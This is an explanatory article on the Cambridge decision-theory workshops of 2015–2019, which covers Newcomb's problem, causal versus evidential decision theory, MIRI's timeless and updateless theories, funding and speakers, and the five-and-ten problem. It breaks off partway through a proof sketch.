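# The Cambridge workshops on decision theory and the future of artificial intelligence

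## Newcomb's problem, two decision theories and the institutions involved

Four academic meetings between 2015 and 2019 brought together philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to discuss how a rational agent, human or artificial, should choose. The Faculty of Philosophy at Cambridge hosted the first, a conference on Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence, from 13 to 19 May 2015. Two Cambridge philosophers, Huw Price and Arif Ahmed, organised it with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the theory of safe advanced AI. According to CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*, the conference was about agents whose expectations about what they will decide influence their decisions.

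The other three meetings belong to a separate series, Decision Theory and the Future of Artificial Intelligence. According to the series' website, they took place at Trinity College, Cambridge, on 28–31 July 2017; in Munich on 27–28 July 2018; and at the Australian National University in Canberra on 26–27 August 2019. The organisers planned a fourth workshop at Peking University for August 2020 but cancelled it because of Covid-19.

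Whether the workshops changed anyone's mind is easier to judge from what people wrote before and after them than from who attended, since a philosopher can sit through a week of talks without changing his opinions. Most of that writing concerns Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### Expected utility and the two theories

Decision theory is the study of rational choice. In its standard form, an agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number expressing how much the agent wants it, and assigns each possible state of the world a probability. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A rational agent performs the act with the highest expected utility.

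Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a student who decides that studying for an exam is pointless because the effort will be wasted whether he passes or fails. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities used to weigh outcomes therefore have to depend on the act, and philosophers have two accounts of how.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news, that is, the one with the highest expected value given that one does it. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

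EDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given that the agent does A, and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in Sᵢ. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives figures for the student's choice. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without, because not studying is more fun. Failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. The chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.2 without. Studying then comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

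Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best results. Robert Stalnaker proposed one formula for it in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978:

CDT: EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The expression A > Sᵢ stands for the conditional "if the agent were to do A, Sᵢ would obtain". The two formulas agree for the student, because studying causes the student to pass. They can disagree when an act is a sign of some state but does not cause it. Weirich illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. A toss that lands heads is evidence that the next will too, but has no influence on it.

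### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

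| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the agent's confidence that the prediction is right, whichever way the agent chooses, and let utility be proportional to money. Under EDT the two acts are worth:

One box: p × 1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

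Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is greater than 0.5005. At p = 0.5005, each act has an expected value of $500,500. At p = 0.95, the expected value is $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both.

Under CDT the choice does not depend on p, even if the predictor is perfect. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the choice cannot change that. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

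The EDT threshold is low enough that the two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that a 2012 argument by Ahmed and Price, based on the better average return of one-boxing, assumed a 95% reliable predictor but also works at 51%. However, the p in the formula is the agent's confidence in this particular prediction, which need not match the predictor's record. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, an agent might think he is among the other 10%, and then the 90% figure is no guide to his own case.

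The case for taking one box rests mostly on how past players did. Those who took one box almost always left with a million, and most who took both left with a thousand. If a player's only aim is money, it seems perverse to join the poorer group on purpose.

Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers were lucky in their options. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to people who fly business class, who are richer than those in economy but did not become rich by buying the ticket. The textbook also imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay better. She would signal "both" whether the box was empty or full, and an agent who already knows this hardly needs to wait for the signal. A worse problem for EDT is that an agent who follows it would pay the predictor $100,000 *not* to reveal what is in the box. If the agent saw the contents, it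 would take both boxes whatever they were, and at p = 0.95 that prospect is worth only $51,000. Paying to stay ignorant and then taking one box is worth $850,000.

EDT also has awkward implications in more ordinary cases. Suppose someone believes that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of having the gene, but does no harm. With the textbook's utilities, and a probability of cancer of 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers, EDT gives smoking a value of −7 and abstaining −2. According to EDT, then, the smoker should quit to avoid evidence of a disease that quitting cannot prevent. Defenders of EDT have answers to this case, but many philosophers find the theory hard to accept because of it, much as CDT's poor winnings in Newcomb's problem put people off CDT.

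Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after half a century. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited in the reference article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. With opinion so evenly divided for so long, it would have been unusual for anyone to change sides at any of the four meetings.

### Why the dispute could matter to AI

A computer program might face something close to Newcomb's predictor, which no human has met, because another party can read the program's code, simulate it on the same inputs before it acts, or run many copies of it at once. The nearest case in the philosophical literature is a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Gibbard and Harper recognised this as a Newcomb problem for each player, as did Lewis a year later.

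Two suspects sit in separate rooms. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing gives each suspect a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so a CDT agent confesses. Suppose each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice. Under EDT, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, so an EDT agent stays silent. If the suspects are exact copies of a deterministic program with identical inputs, that confidence rises to 100%. Two CDT copies then serve five years each, while two EDT copies serve one. A defender of CDT will say, correctly, that neither copy could have done better by its own act, given what the other did, but whoever built them may still prefer the one-year outcome.

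Weirich notes that a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box ahead of time, while still holding that the act itself is irrational. An engineer designing an agent works before the agent faces the boxes, so it seems that an engineer who accepts CDT could have good causal reasons to build a machine that does not follow it.

Standard AI theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that without this separation, expected utility is no longer straightforward to calculate. They extended both theories to agents that act, observe and act again. They found one natural extension of CDT and two of EDT, so a designer who settled on EDT would still have to choose between its two extensions.

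Soares and Fallenstein of MIRI drew a stronger conclusion in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They argued that decision theory is necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests, and that neither of the two standard theories philosophers were debating describes an ideal that such systems could approximate.

Some people who worried about AI doubted that this kind of research would help. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had advisers and outside academics review MIRI's main theoretical programme. It judged that the programme had made limited progress and had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other work, though it called its judgement of the potential tentative. The advisers broadly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large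 neural networks. None of the five results under review was about decision theory as such (four concerned uncertainty about mathematical statements and one concerned systems that reason about themselves), but the doubt about relevance also applies to decision theory.

The organisers of the later workshops made a looser case for the subject. In *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”*, Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) mentioned algorithms that choose news feeds or recommend prison sentences, and asked what standards should be used to judge such decisions. They also thought decision theory was a good subject to build a research community around, because philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists all work on it. People can join such a community without giving up their views on Newcomb's problem.

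### The institutions, the people and the money

Price, then Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, became interested in AI risk partly by chance. According to CSER (2021), he shared a cab in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and they began talking about global catastrophes. In 2012 they founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees to study threats to human survival, especially those from new technology.

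In December 2015, CSER announced in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) that the Leverhulme Trust had given £10 million for a second Cambridge centre, which would study the near-term and long-term opportunities and challenges of AI. The proposal came partly from CSER, but the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) was to be independent, with Price as its director. Its partners were Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015).

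Hannes Leitgeb founded the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP) at LMU Munich in October 2010 to apply mathematical methods to philosophical problems, and Stephan Hartmann joined him as co-director two years later, according to the center. Hartmann works on the philosophy of science and on formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. The MCMP had no special concern with AI risk.

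MIRI is older than any of these institutions and is not part of a university. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years mostly publicising the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research. It spent $1.65 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper on idealized decision theory, was a research fellow at MIRI at the time of the Cambridge conference and was about to become its executive director (MIRI 2015).

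Tallinn connects the two sides. He co-founded CSER, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his contributions as $1,631,447 in total, including matching funds. This is a running total, so it does not show how much he had given by 2015. His support for both sides is also not evidence that they share opinions.

Yang Liu, lead author of the 2021 editorial, came to Cambridge after the May conference with MIRI. In October 2015 Price introduced him as a postdoctoral researcher who had just come to CSER from Columbia, and invited students to a graduate seminar on decision theory that the two would run. They hoped to get far enough to see why the philosophical problems of decision theory seemed relevant to "friendly AI", an older name for AI that is safe and beneficial. Price assigned the introduction to Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) for the first meeting. He did not mention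 MIRI or the May conference.

The 2015 conference and the workshop series had different funders. According to the conference notice, *SELF-PREDICTION IN DECISION THEORY AND AI*, MIRI funded the conference, and two philosophical charities, the Analysis Trust and the Mind Association, provided bursaries for graduate students. The workshop series grew out of a CSER project with a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. CSER, CFI and MCMP launched the series; MIRI was not a founding partner. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists the grant as $2,744,668, with Price as director, for work from October 2015 to September 2018. The grant covered research on extreme technological risks in general, of which decision theory was a small part. A partnership between Cambridge and LMU Munich also supported the workshops. The Templeton grant had expired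 by August 2019, when the organisers held the Canberra meeting with the Australian National University's Humanising Machine Intelligence project.

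## What the Cambridge philosophers and MIRI held before 2015

By the end of 2014, Ahmed and Price agreed with MIRI's researchers that an agent facing a good enough predictor should take one box. But the two groups had different arguments, which lead to different choices when the agent can see into both boxes or the predictor is an ordinary human.

### Ahmed and the tickle defence

Most philosophers think that a rational agent needs to know what its options would cause. In *Evidence, decision and causality* (2014), Ahmed, then a Senior Lecturer at Cambridge, argued that the agent needs to know only what its options are evidence for. He looked for counterexamples in economics, quantum mechanics and philosophical thought experiments.

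A defender of EDT first has to answer the smoking gene problem, in which the theory seems to recommend that the smoker quit for no benefit. Ahmed had been writing about such "medical Newcomb problems" since 2005. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) cites Ahmed's book for a recent version of the standard reply, the tickle defence.

The reply goes as follows. If the gene makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to. A smoker who is making up his mind can feel that craving (the "tickle") before he decides. Once he has taken the craving into account, his decision gives him no further information about his genes:

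P(gene | craving & smoke) = P(gene | craving & abstain)

Under EDT, smoking had an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, because abstainers in general had a lower chance of cancer. But if people with this smoker's craving have a 0.8 chance of cancer whether or not they give in to it, and cancer has a utility of −10, abstaining is worth −8. Smoking is still worth −7, so EDT now recommends smoking, as CDT does.

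The defence works only for people with self-knowledge. Price reviewed the old debate about it in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), which he revised for publication in 2012. Lewis, a committed two-boxer, conceded that no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent with full self-knowledge, but thought that decision theory should also advise the rest of us. Paul Horwich answered that one can always stipulate a correlation that no craving explains, but that the case is then as unrealistic as Newcomb's own, and intuitions about it carry little authority. His answer is reasonable, but it is awkward for one-boxers, who want people to trust their intuitions about Newcomb's rich and poor players.

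The tickle defence also implies that an EDT agent takes both boxes if the predictor knows no more about the agent's choice than the agent can learn by introspection. In that case, the choice is no longer evidence about what the opaque box contains. Abram Demski of MIRI made this point years later in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of Open Philanthropy.

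### Price on causation and the deliberating agent

Price thought he could end the dispute between CDT and EDT by changing how philosophers understand causation. He began with a problem for Lewis. God offers you a bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if you correctly call heads and $50 if you correctly call tails. Satan truthfully adds that when you bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. Calling heads is worth $50 and calling tails $25 if you go by the coin's objective chances, but $1 and $49.50 if you go by Satan's information.

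Lewis held that someone with a reliable crystal ball should follow it and ignore the chances, so on his view of chance you should bet on tails. If you may also decline to bet, Satan's information is only about how the coin lands if you bet, and Lewis's version of CDT excludes probabilities that are conditional on the act. A follower of Lewis would bet on tails if he had to bet and on heads if he could refuse, which is odd, because nobody would refuse a free bet. Lewis had noticed that such cases were troublesome and said he had no firm views about them.

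Price concluded that evidence should take priority over causation, just as Lewis let it take priority over chance. He proposed that an event B causally depends on an act A if and only if an expert agent, working out the value of bringing A about, would give B a different probability on the supposition of A. On this definition, if the choice is evidence about the opaque box, the contents of the box causally depend on the choice, even though the predictor filled it earlier. CDT then also favours taking only the opaque box. Two-boxers argue that a one-boxer would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. On Price's view, she can deny this, because by her standards she would have had $1,000 in total.

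Price expected critics to call this a verbal trick. He was willing to let them keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" if they admitted that causes in that sense sometimes fail to guide rational choice. If they insisted that causes always do, he wanted them to explain why. Lewis had called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", which Price took as a sign that two-boxers had no explanation to offer. But the deadlock is also a sign that one-boxers have failed to persuade their opponents, and a two-boxer may feel that her view needs no more defence than Price's.

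The definition mentions an agent because Price thought that people who are deciding cannot view their own acts as an observer would. A doctor who watches a stranger light a cigarette can treat it as a symptom of the gene, but according to Price the smoker cannot, because while he deliberates he has to regard his act as uncaused. Price borrowed the idea from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who called his own present action an "ultimate contingency".

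Price sorted the cases by imagining a lottery that assigns people to acts. If the lottery decides who smokes, smokers and abstainers will carry the gene equally often, so smoking is no evidence of the gene for someone who is deciding freely. If the lottery decides who takes one box, a predictor with supernatural foresight will still be right, and the one-boxers will still end up richer. A predictor who relied on psychology would do no better than chance at predicting the lottery. Price thought that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking both boxes when facing a predictor of this second kind.

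### Joyce's defence of CDT and a coin toss in Damascus

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, was a leading defender of CDT. He defended taking both boxes in 1999, and by 2012 he was working on another problem, choices that undermine themselves. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) discussed Andy Egan's Murder Lesion example.

You have a gun aimed at a despot. Killing him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30 because he will take revenge, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder and makes their hands shake. 80% of those with the lesion shoot, and all who shoot miss. Only 10% of those without it shoot, and all who shoot hit.

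Your initial probability of having the lesion is 0.2, so by CDT's formula shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Egan concluded that CDT requires you to shoot, and he thought this was clearly wrong because two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. EDT's formula uses the two-thirds figure, so by EDT shooting is worth about −16.7 and you should not shoot.

Joyce replied that Egan had stopped the calculation too early. In blackjack, it would be silly to ask for another card before looking at the one lying face down in front of you. In the same way, an agent should act on its estimates only after using all the free evidence about what its acts would cause, and one piece of evidence is that shooting currently looks best. That makes you more confident that you will shoot, hence more confident that you have the lesion, and shooting begins to look worse. If you start to lean against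 shooting, the evidence pushes you back. You settle only when your probability of having the lesion reaches 0.25:

0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0

Shooting and not shooting are now equally good, and Joyce held that you may do either, although you will regret whichever you choose. He attributed the strong intuition against shooting to the sort of stable error that psychologists have found in many human choices. A defender of any unpopular theory could say the same, so his case depends mainly on his argument about evidence.

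Joyce also thought EDT was wrong to value shooting as if you were certain to shoot, and not shooting as if you were certain not to, when you should value both using the beliefs you actually have. Those beliefs have to include probabilities for your own acts, which Joyce accepted and Price rejected.

Ahmed's article "Dicing with Death" (2014) presents a harder case for CDT. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and is waiting for you there. For one dollar you can let a coin decide, and Death cannot predict the coin. As the blog post *Dicing with death* explains, paying cuts your chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2, and yet CDT seems to advise against it. Let V be the value of your life in dollars and c your confidence that Death is in Damascus. By CDT's formula:

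Go to Aleppo: c × V

Stay in Damascus: (1 − c) × V

Toss the coin: V/2 − 1

One of the two cities is always worth at least V/2, so the coin is always worth at least a dollar less than the better city. Joyce's process of deliberation does not change this, because it ends at c = 1/2, where the coin is worth exactly a dollar less than either city. An EDT agent gives itself almost no chance of surviving if it picks a city itself, so it pays for the coin.

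Two-boxers can say that the one-boxers in Newcomb's problem got rich because they had better options, but that reply does not seem to work here. Every traveller has the same three options, a deadly city, a safe city and a coin, and those who refuse to pay for the coin nearly always die. A defender of CDT can still say that the dollar buys nothing, since a traveller at c = 1/2 already thinks he has an even chance of surviving. But the traveller also knows that those who think this and refuse to pay usually die.

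Ahmed also drew on physics to argue against CDT. When a CDT agent compares its options, it holds fixed whatever it cannot influence, including the distant past and the laws of nature. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what the agent will do, so it cannot hold both fixed and consider doing something else. The blog post *Decision-making under determinism* identifies this as the problem underlying Ahmed's arguments of 2013 and 2014. In *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) considered a quantum experiment on pairs of separated particles. For three of eight hypotheses about the experiment, they constructed decision problems in which CDT conflicts with both EDT and the experimental statistics.

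### Timeless and updateless decision theory

MIRI's researchers came to the subject from computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. A TDT agent treats itself as a computation that may be running in several places, and chooses as if it controlled the output in all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if the predictor has simulated it, because the same computation has already run inside the predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent stays silent if its accomplice is an exact copy.

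This resembles EDT, but a TDT agent does not take every correlation into account. A gene does not run the smoker's decision procedure, so a TDT agent can smoke without a tickle defence. It still needs logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would follow if a fixed computation had given a different output.

Wei Dai, who was not on MIRI's staff, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before receiving any observations. It differs from a TDT agent in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gets you nothing, so a TDT agent refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5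 × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, UDT and functional decision theory, which MIRI proposed in 2017, replaced TDT because it fails on problems like this.

In 2014 Soares argued that problems like Newcomb's are the norm in human life, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. One of his examples was a job interview. A candidate who arrives looking confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whatever he does next. A candidate who arrives looking shy gets nothing if he acts timidly, and loses $10 worth of dignity if he acts boldly. Once he is in the room, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly and may be better. But candidates who will reason this way look shy when they walk in, so they do not get the job.

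Soares granted that a CDT agent who saw the interview coming would commit itself to boldness, but he argued that it would then have to stop reasoning causally during the interview. He expected a sufficiently intelligent machine that used CDT to rewrite itself for the same reason, though he admitted it was not yet clear what the machine should use instead.

The argument is weaker for humans than for a program whose code another party has read, which is much closer to the ideal case. A candidate can think of a new reason to be timid after the interviewer has looked him over, and his face cannot have shown a decision he had not yet made. Similarly, if Price's lottery assigns some candidates to be bold and they learn this only after sitting down, they will have looked no more confident at the door than the others. By Price's standard, most of Soares's everyday examples would then be cases for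 ordinary causal reasoning.

### The transparent Newcomb problem

EDT and UDT differ most clearly in a variant of Newcomb's problem, which Greene traces to Gibbard and Harper, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, has put $1,000,000 in the first box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. The agent sees the $1,000,000 in the first box.

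A CDT agent reasons, as before, that its choice cannot change the contents, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000.

When the box was opaque, an EDT agent had a reason to take only that box, because doing so was evidence that it was full. Now the agent already knows that it is full. The probability of the million is 1 whichever choice it makes, so, like the CDT agent, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, both agents again take both, for $1,000 instead of nothing.

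A UDT agent asks which policy it would have chosen before looking. There are four:

| If the first box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = $10,010 |

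The best policy is to take only the one box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. An agent who follows this policy and finds the box full therefore gives up $1,000 that it can see. Greene reports that Frank Arntzenius, a philosopher who wrote about these problems in 2008, called people who endorse this "insane".

Greene explains the disagreement by saying that the two camps vary different things. One varies the act and keeps the contents of the boxes fixed, so taking both always earns $1,000 more. The other varies the decision theory and lets the predictor respond to it, so agents whose theory tells them to take one box usually find $1 million in it. Both calculations are correct, but the camps disagree about whether rationality is a property of single acts or of the procedures that produce them.

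### Agreement and disagreement at the start of 2015

| | Ahmed (EDT) | Price | Joyce (CDT) | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, near-perfect predictor | One box | One box | Both | One box |
| Transparent box, seen to be full | Both, if he follows EDT | Doubts that it is a real choice | Both, if he follows CDT | One box |
| Smoking gene | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |

Price's entry in the middle row is a question because he left open whether an agent who can see the million could still believe both that its choice is evidence about the prediction and that it has a choice to make.

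Ahmed, Price and MIRI all took seriously the argument against CDT that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers. Philosophers call this argument "Why ain'cha rich?" MIRI also used it against EDT, and Greene lists the 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein among the works that do so. Ahmed could not have accepted that use of the argument without giving up EDT, because an EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes and is therefore unlikely to see it.

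Ahmed, Price and Joyce asked what it is rational for someone already in a situation to do, given the evidence he has, while Soares asked how to build a machine that would do well in situations its designers had not foreseen. The philosophers were reading one another. Price thanks Ahmed, Joyce and Egan in his acknowledgements but does not mention anyone from MIRI there, and his bibliography lists neither Yudkowsky nor Dai.

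## The 2015 Cambridge conference organised with MIRI

The May 2015 conference on self-prediction took place at Newnham College, Cambridge, over six days, with the Sunday off. Ahmed's notice, *SELF-PREDICTION IN DECISION THEORY AND AI*, promised free registration but warned that space was limited. It did not give the amount of MIRI's funding. Most speakers had about two hours each, according to the provisional programme in the University of Cambridge's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence Conference*:

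| Day | Speakers, in order |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 13 May | Arif Ahmed (a tutorial for newcomers), Huw Price, Julia Haas |
| Thursday 14 May | Wlodek Rabinowicz, Kenny Easwaran, Preston Greene, Joseph Halpern |
| Friday 15 May | Katie Steele, Jenann Ismael, H. Orri Stefánsson; public lecture by Stuart Russell |
| Saturday 16 May | Benja Fallenstein, Reuben Stern, Nate Soares, Stuart Armstrong |
| Monday 18 May | Patrick LaVictoire, Catrin Campbell-Moore, James Joyce, Alan Hájek |
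| Tuesday 19 May | Stuart Russell, Vladimir Slepnev |

Three of the twenty speakers, Soares, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, worked for MIRI. Armstrong, at Oxford, was a MIRI research associate, and Slepnev, who worked at Google, had attended a MIRI workshop. Halpern and Russell were computer scientists at Cornell and Berkeley. The other thirteen were philosophers, who gave almost all the talks in the first three days. Nobody from MIRI spoke until Saturday.

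Afterwards MIRI reported that at least six of the talks had directly discussed issues from its technical agenda. It listed the talks by its three employees, by Armstrong and by Slepnev, along with Russell's public lecture, "The long-term future of (artificial) intelligence". The lecture was a CSER event at Trinity College, so only five of the six talks were part of the conference itself. MIRI listed none of the talks by the thirteen philosophers, although some of them spoke on closely related questions.

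### What a deterministic program could have done

In his talk "What is a what if?", Soares discussed theories of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. He and Fallenstein had already written about counterfactuals in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, which began as a 2014 MIRI technical report. A shorter version, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), appeared at an AI conference in Berlin two months after the Cambridge meeting.

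To choose between two acts, an agent has to compare what would happen if it did each. But a deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible output. If that output is "left", then "the program outputs right" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5", and it is not obvious what would follow if it were true. Ahmed had used a similar point about determinism against CDT. The problem is more pressing for a program than for a person, because a program that can read its own code may be able to work out what it will do.

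EDT's formula breaks down if the agent does work this out. The probability of a state S given an act A is the probability of both together divided by the probability of A:

P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A)

If the agent is certain that it will not do A, this comes to 0/0, which is undefined. A designer could keep the agent slightly unsure of its own choice, but Soares and Fallenstein thought this was unsatisfactory. They imagined an agent that will almost certainly take a worse option, and take the best one only if a cosmic ray hits its hardware. If it takes the best option, it has probably been damaged, so EDT counts the damage against that option. The conditional probability includes information about what might make the agent act that way, which is irrelevant to whether the act is good.

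They also gave an example in which an EDT agent loses a lot of money. An AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly from its code, finds out whether the scandal is real. She then asks the system for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. Her message explains this rule.

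An EDT agent that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But the researcher can foresee this, so she writes to an EDT agent whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are:

Agent that pays when asked: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

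Agent that refuses when asked: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

The tickle defence does not help here, because under the researcher's rule paying is evidence against a scandal however well the agent knows its own motives. A defender of EDT can still say that paying is sensible once the message has arrived. The same disagreement arises over the transparent Newcomb problem, where the sum at stake is much smaller.

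A CDT agent refuses to pay, since paying has no effect on the scandal. But CDT agents have their own problem with blackmail, which affects whether designers need to solve decision theory at all. If a CDT agent would rewrite itself to do better in Newcomb's problem, as Soares expected, designers could perhaps let the machine fix its own decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein argued that the machine would rewrite itself only in part. Before it is copied, a CDT agent will commit to cooperating with its copy, because the commitment causes the copy to cooperate too. Once the copy exists, the agent no longer has a causal reason to make the commitment.

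An attacker can take advantage of this by stealing the agent's code early. Suppose that a researcher has the original code and can release a virus that will cost both her and the agent $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After the theft, but before she decides, the agent can bind itself to refuse. If it is the kind of agent that binds itself, she will see this in the stolen code and will not release the virus. But a CDT agent treats her prediction as independent of anything it does now, so it concludes that a commitment to refuse could only increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculated that such an agent might even pay $49 million to avoid being bound.

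The attack requires both stealing a program's code and predicting its behaviour almost perfectly, including how it will rewrite itself. Code theft is a realistic threat to software, but predicting a large program that accurately is much less realistic.

Soares and Fallenstein concluded that an agent should compare its options by logical counterfactuals, as in TDT, by considering what would happen if its algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs. They credited the idea to Yudkowsky of MIRI and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The idea was difficult to make precise.

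Their first attempt was a graph with a point for the algorithm and arrows to everything that depends on its output. The designer changes the output at that point and follows the arrows. But nobody had a rule for drawing the arrows. An opponent may run the same algorithm in another programming language, or do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Many other programs will partly resemble the agent's, and it is unclear how much each should change.

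The second attempt replaces the graph with a program that represents the whole situation, including the agent, and searches for proofs about that program in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it tries each action in turn, looking for a proof that if the agent takes that action, the outcome follows. It returns the first action for which it finds such a proof.

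In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of an agent, each copy gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The method first looks for a proof that one of the actions leads to 3, and there is none because the copies always act alike. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. It doesn't need to be told where the other copy is, because the proof already accounts for that copy's action. Deciding whether a proof exists can require an infinite search, so no real computer could run the method. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this because they wanted a definition of the best action, which practical programs could then approximate.

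### The five-and-ten problem

Proofs of this kind can go wrong because, in ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is therefore true of any agent that does not take the $10. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrated a possible consequence with the five-and-ten problem, which they traced to work by Fallenstein in 2013.

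An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants only money. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which hand over whichever note it picks. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. An agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks foolproof.

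The argument depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose that a system of axioms can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

Here is how it applies to the agent:

1. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0".
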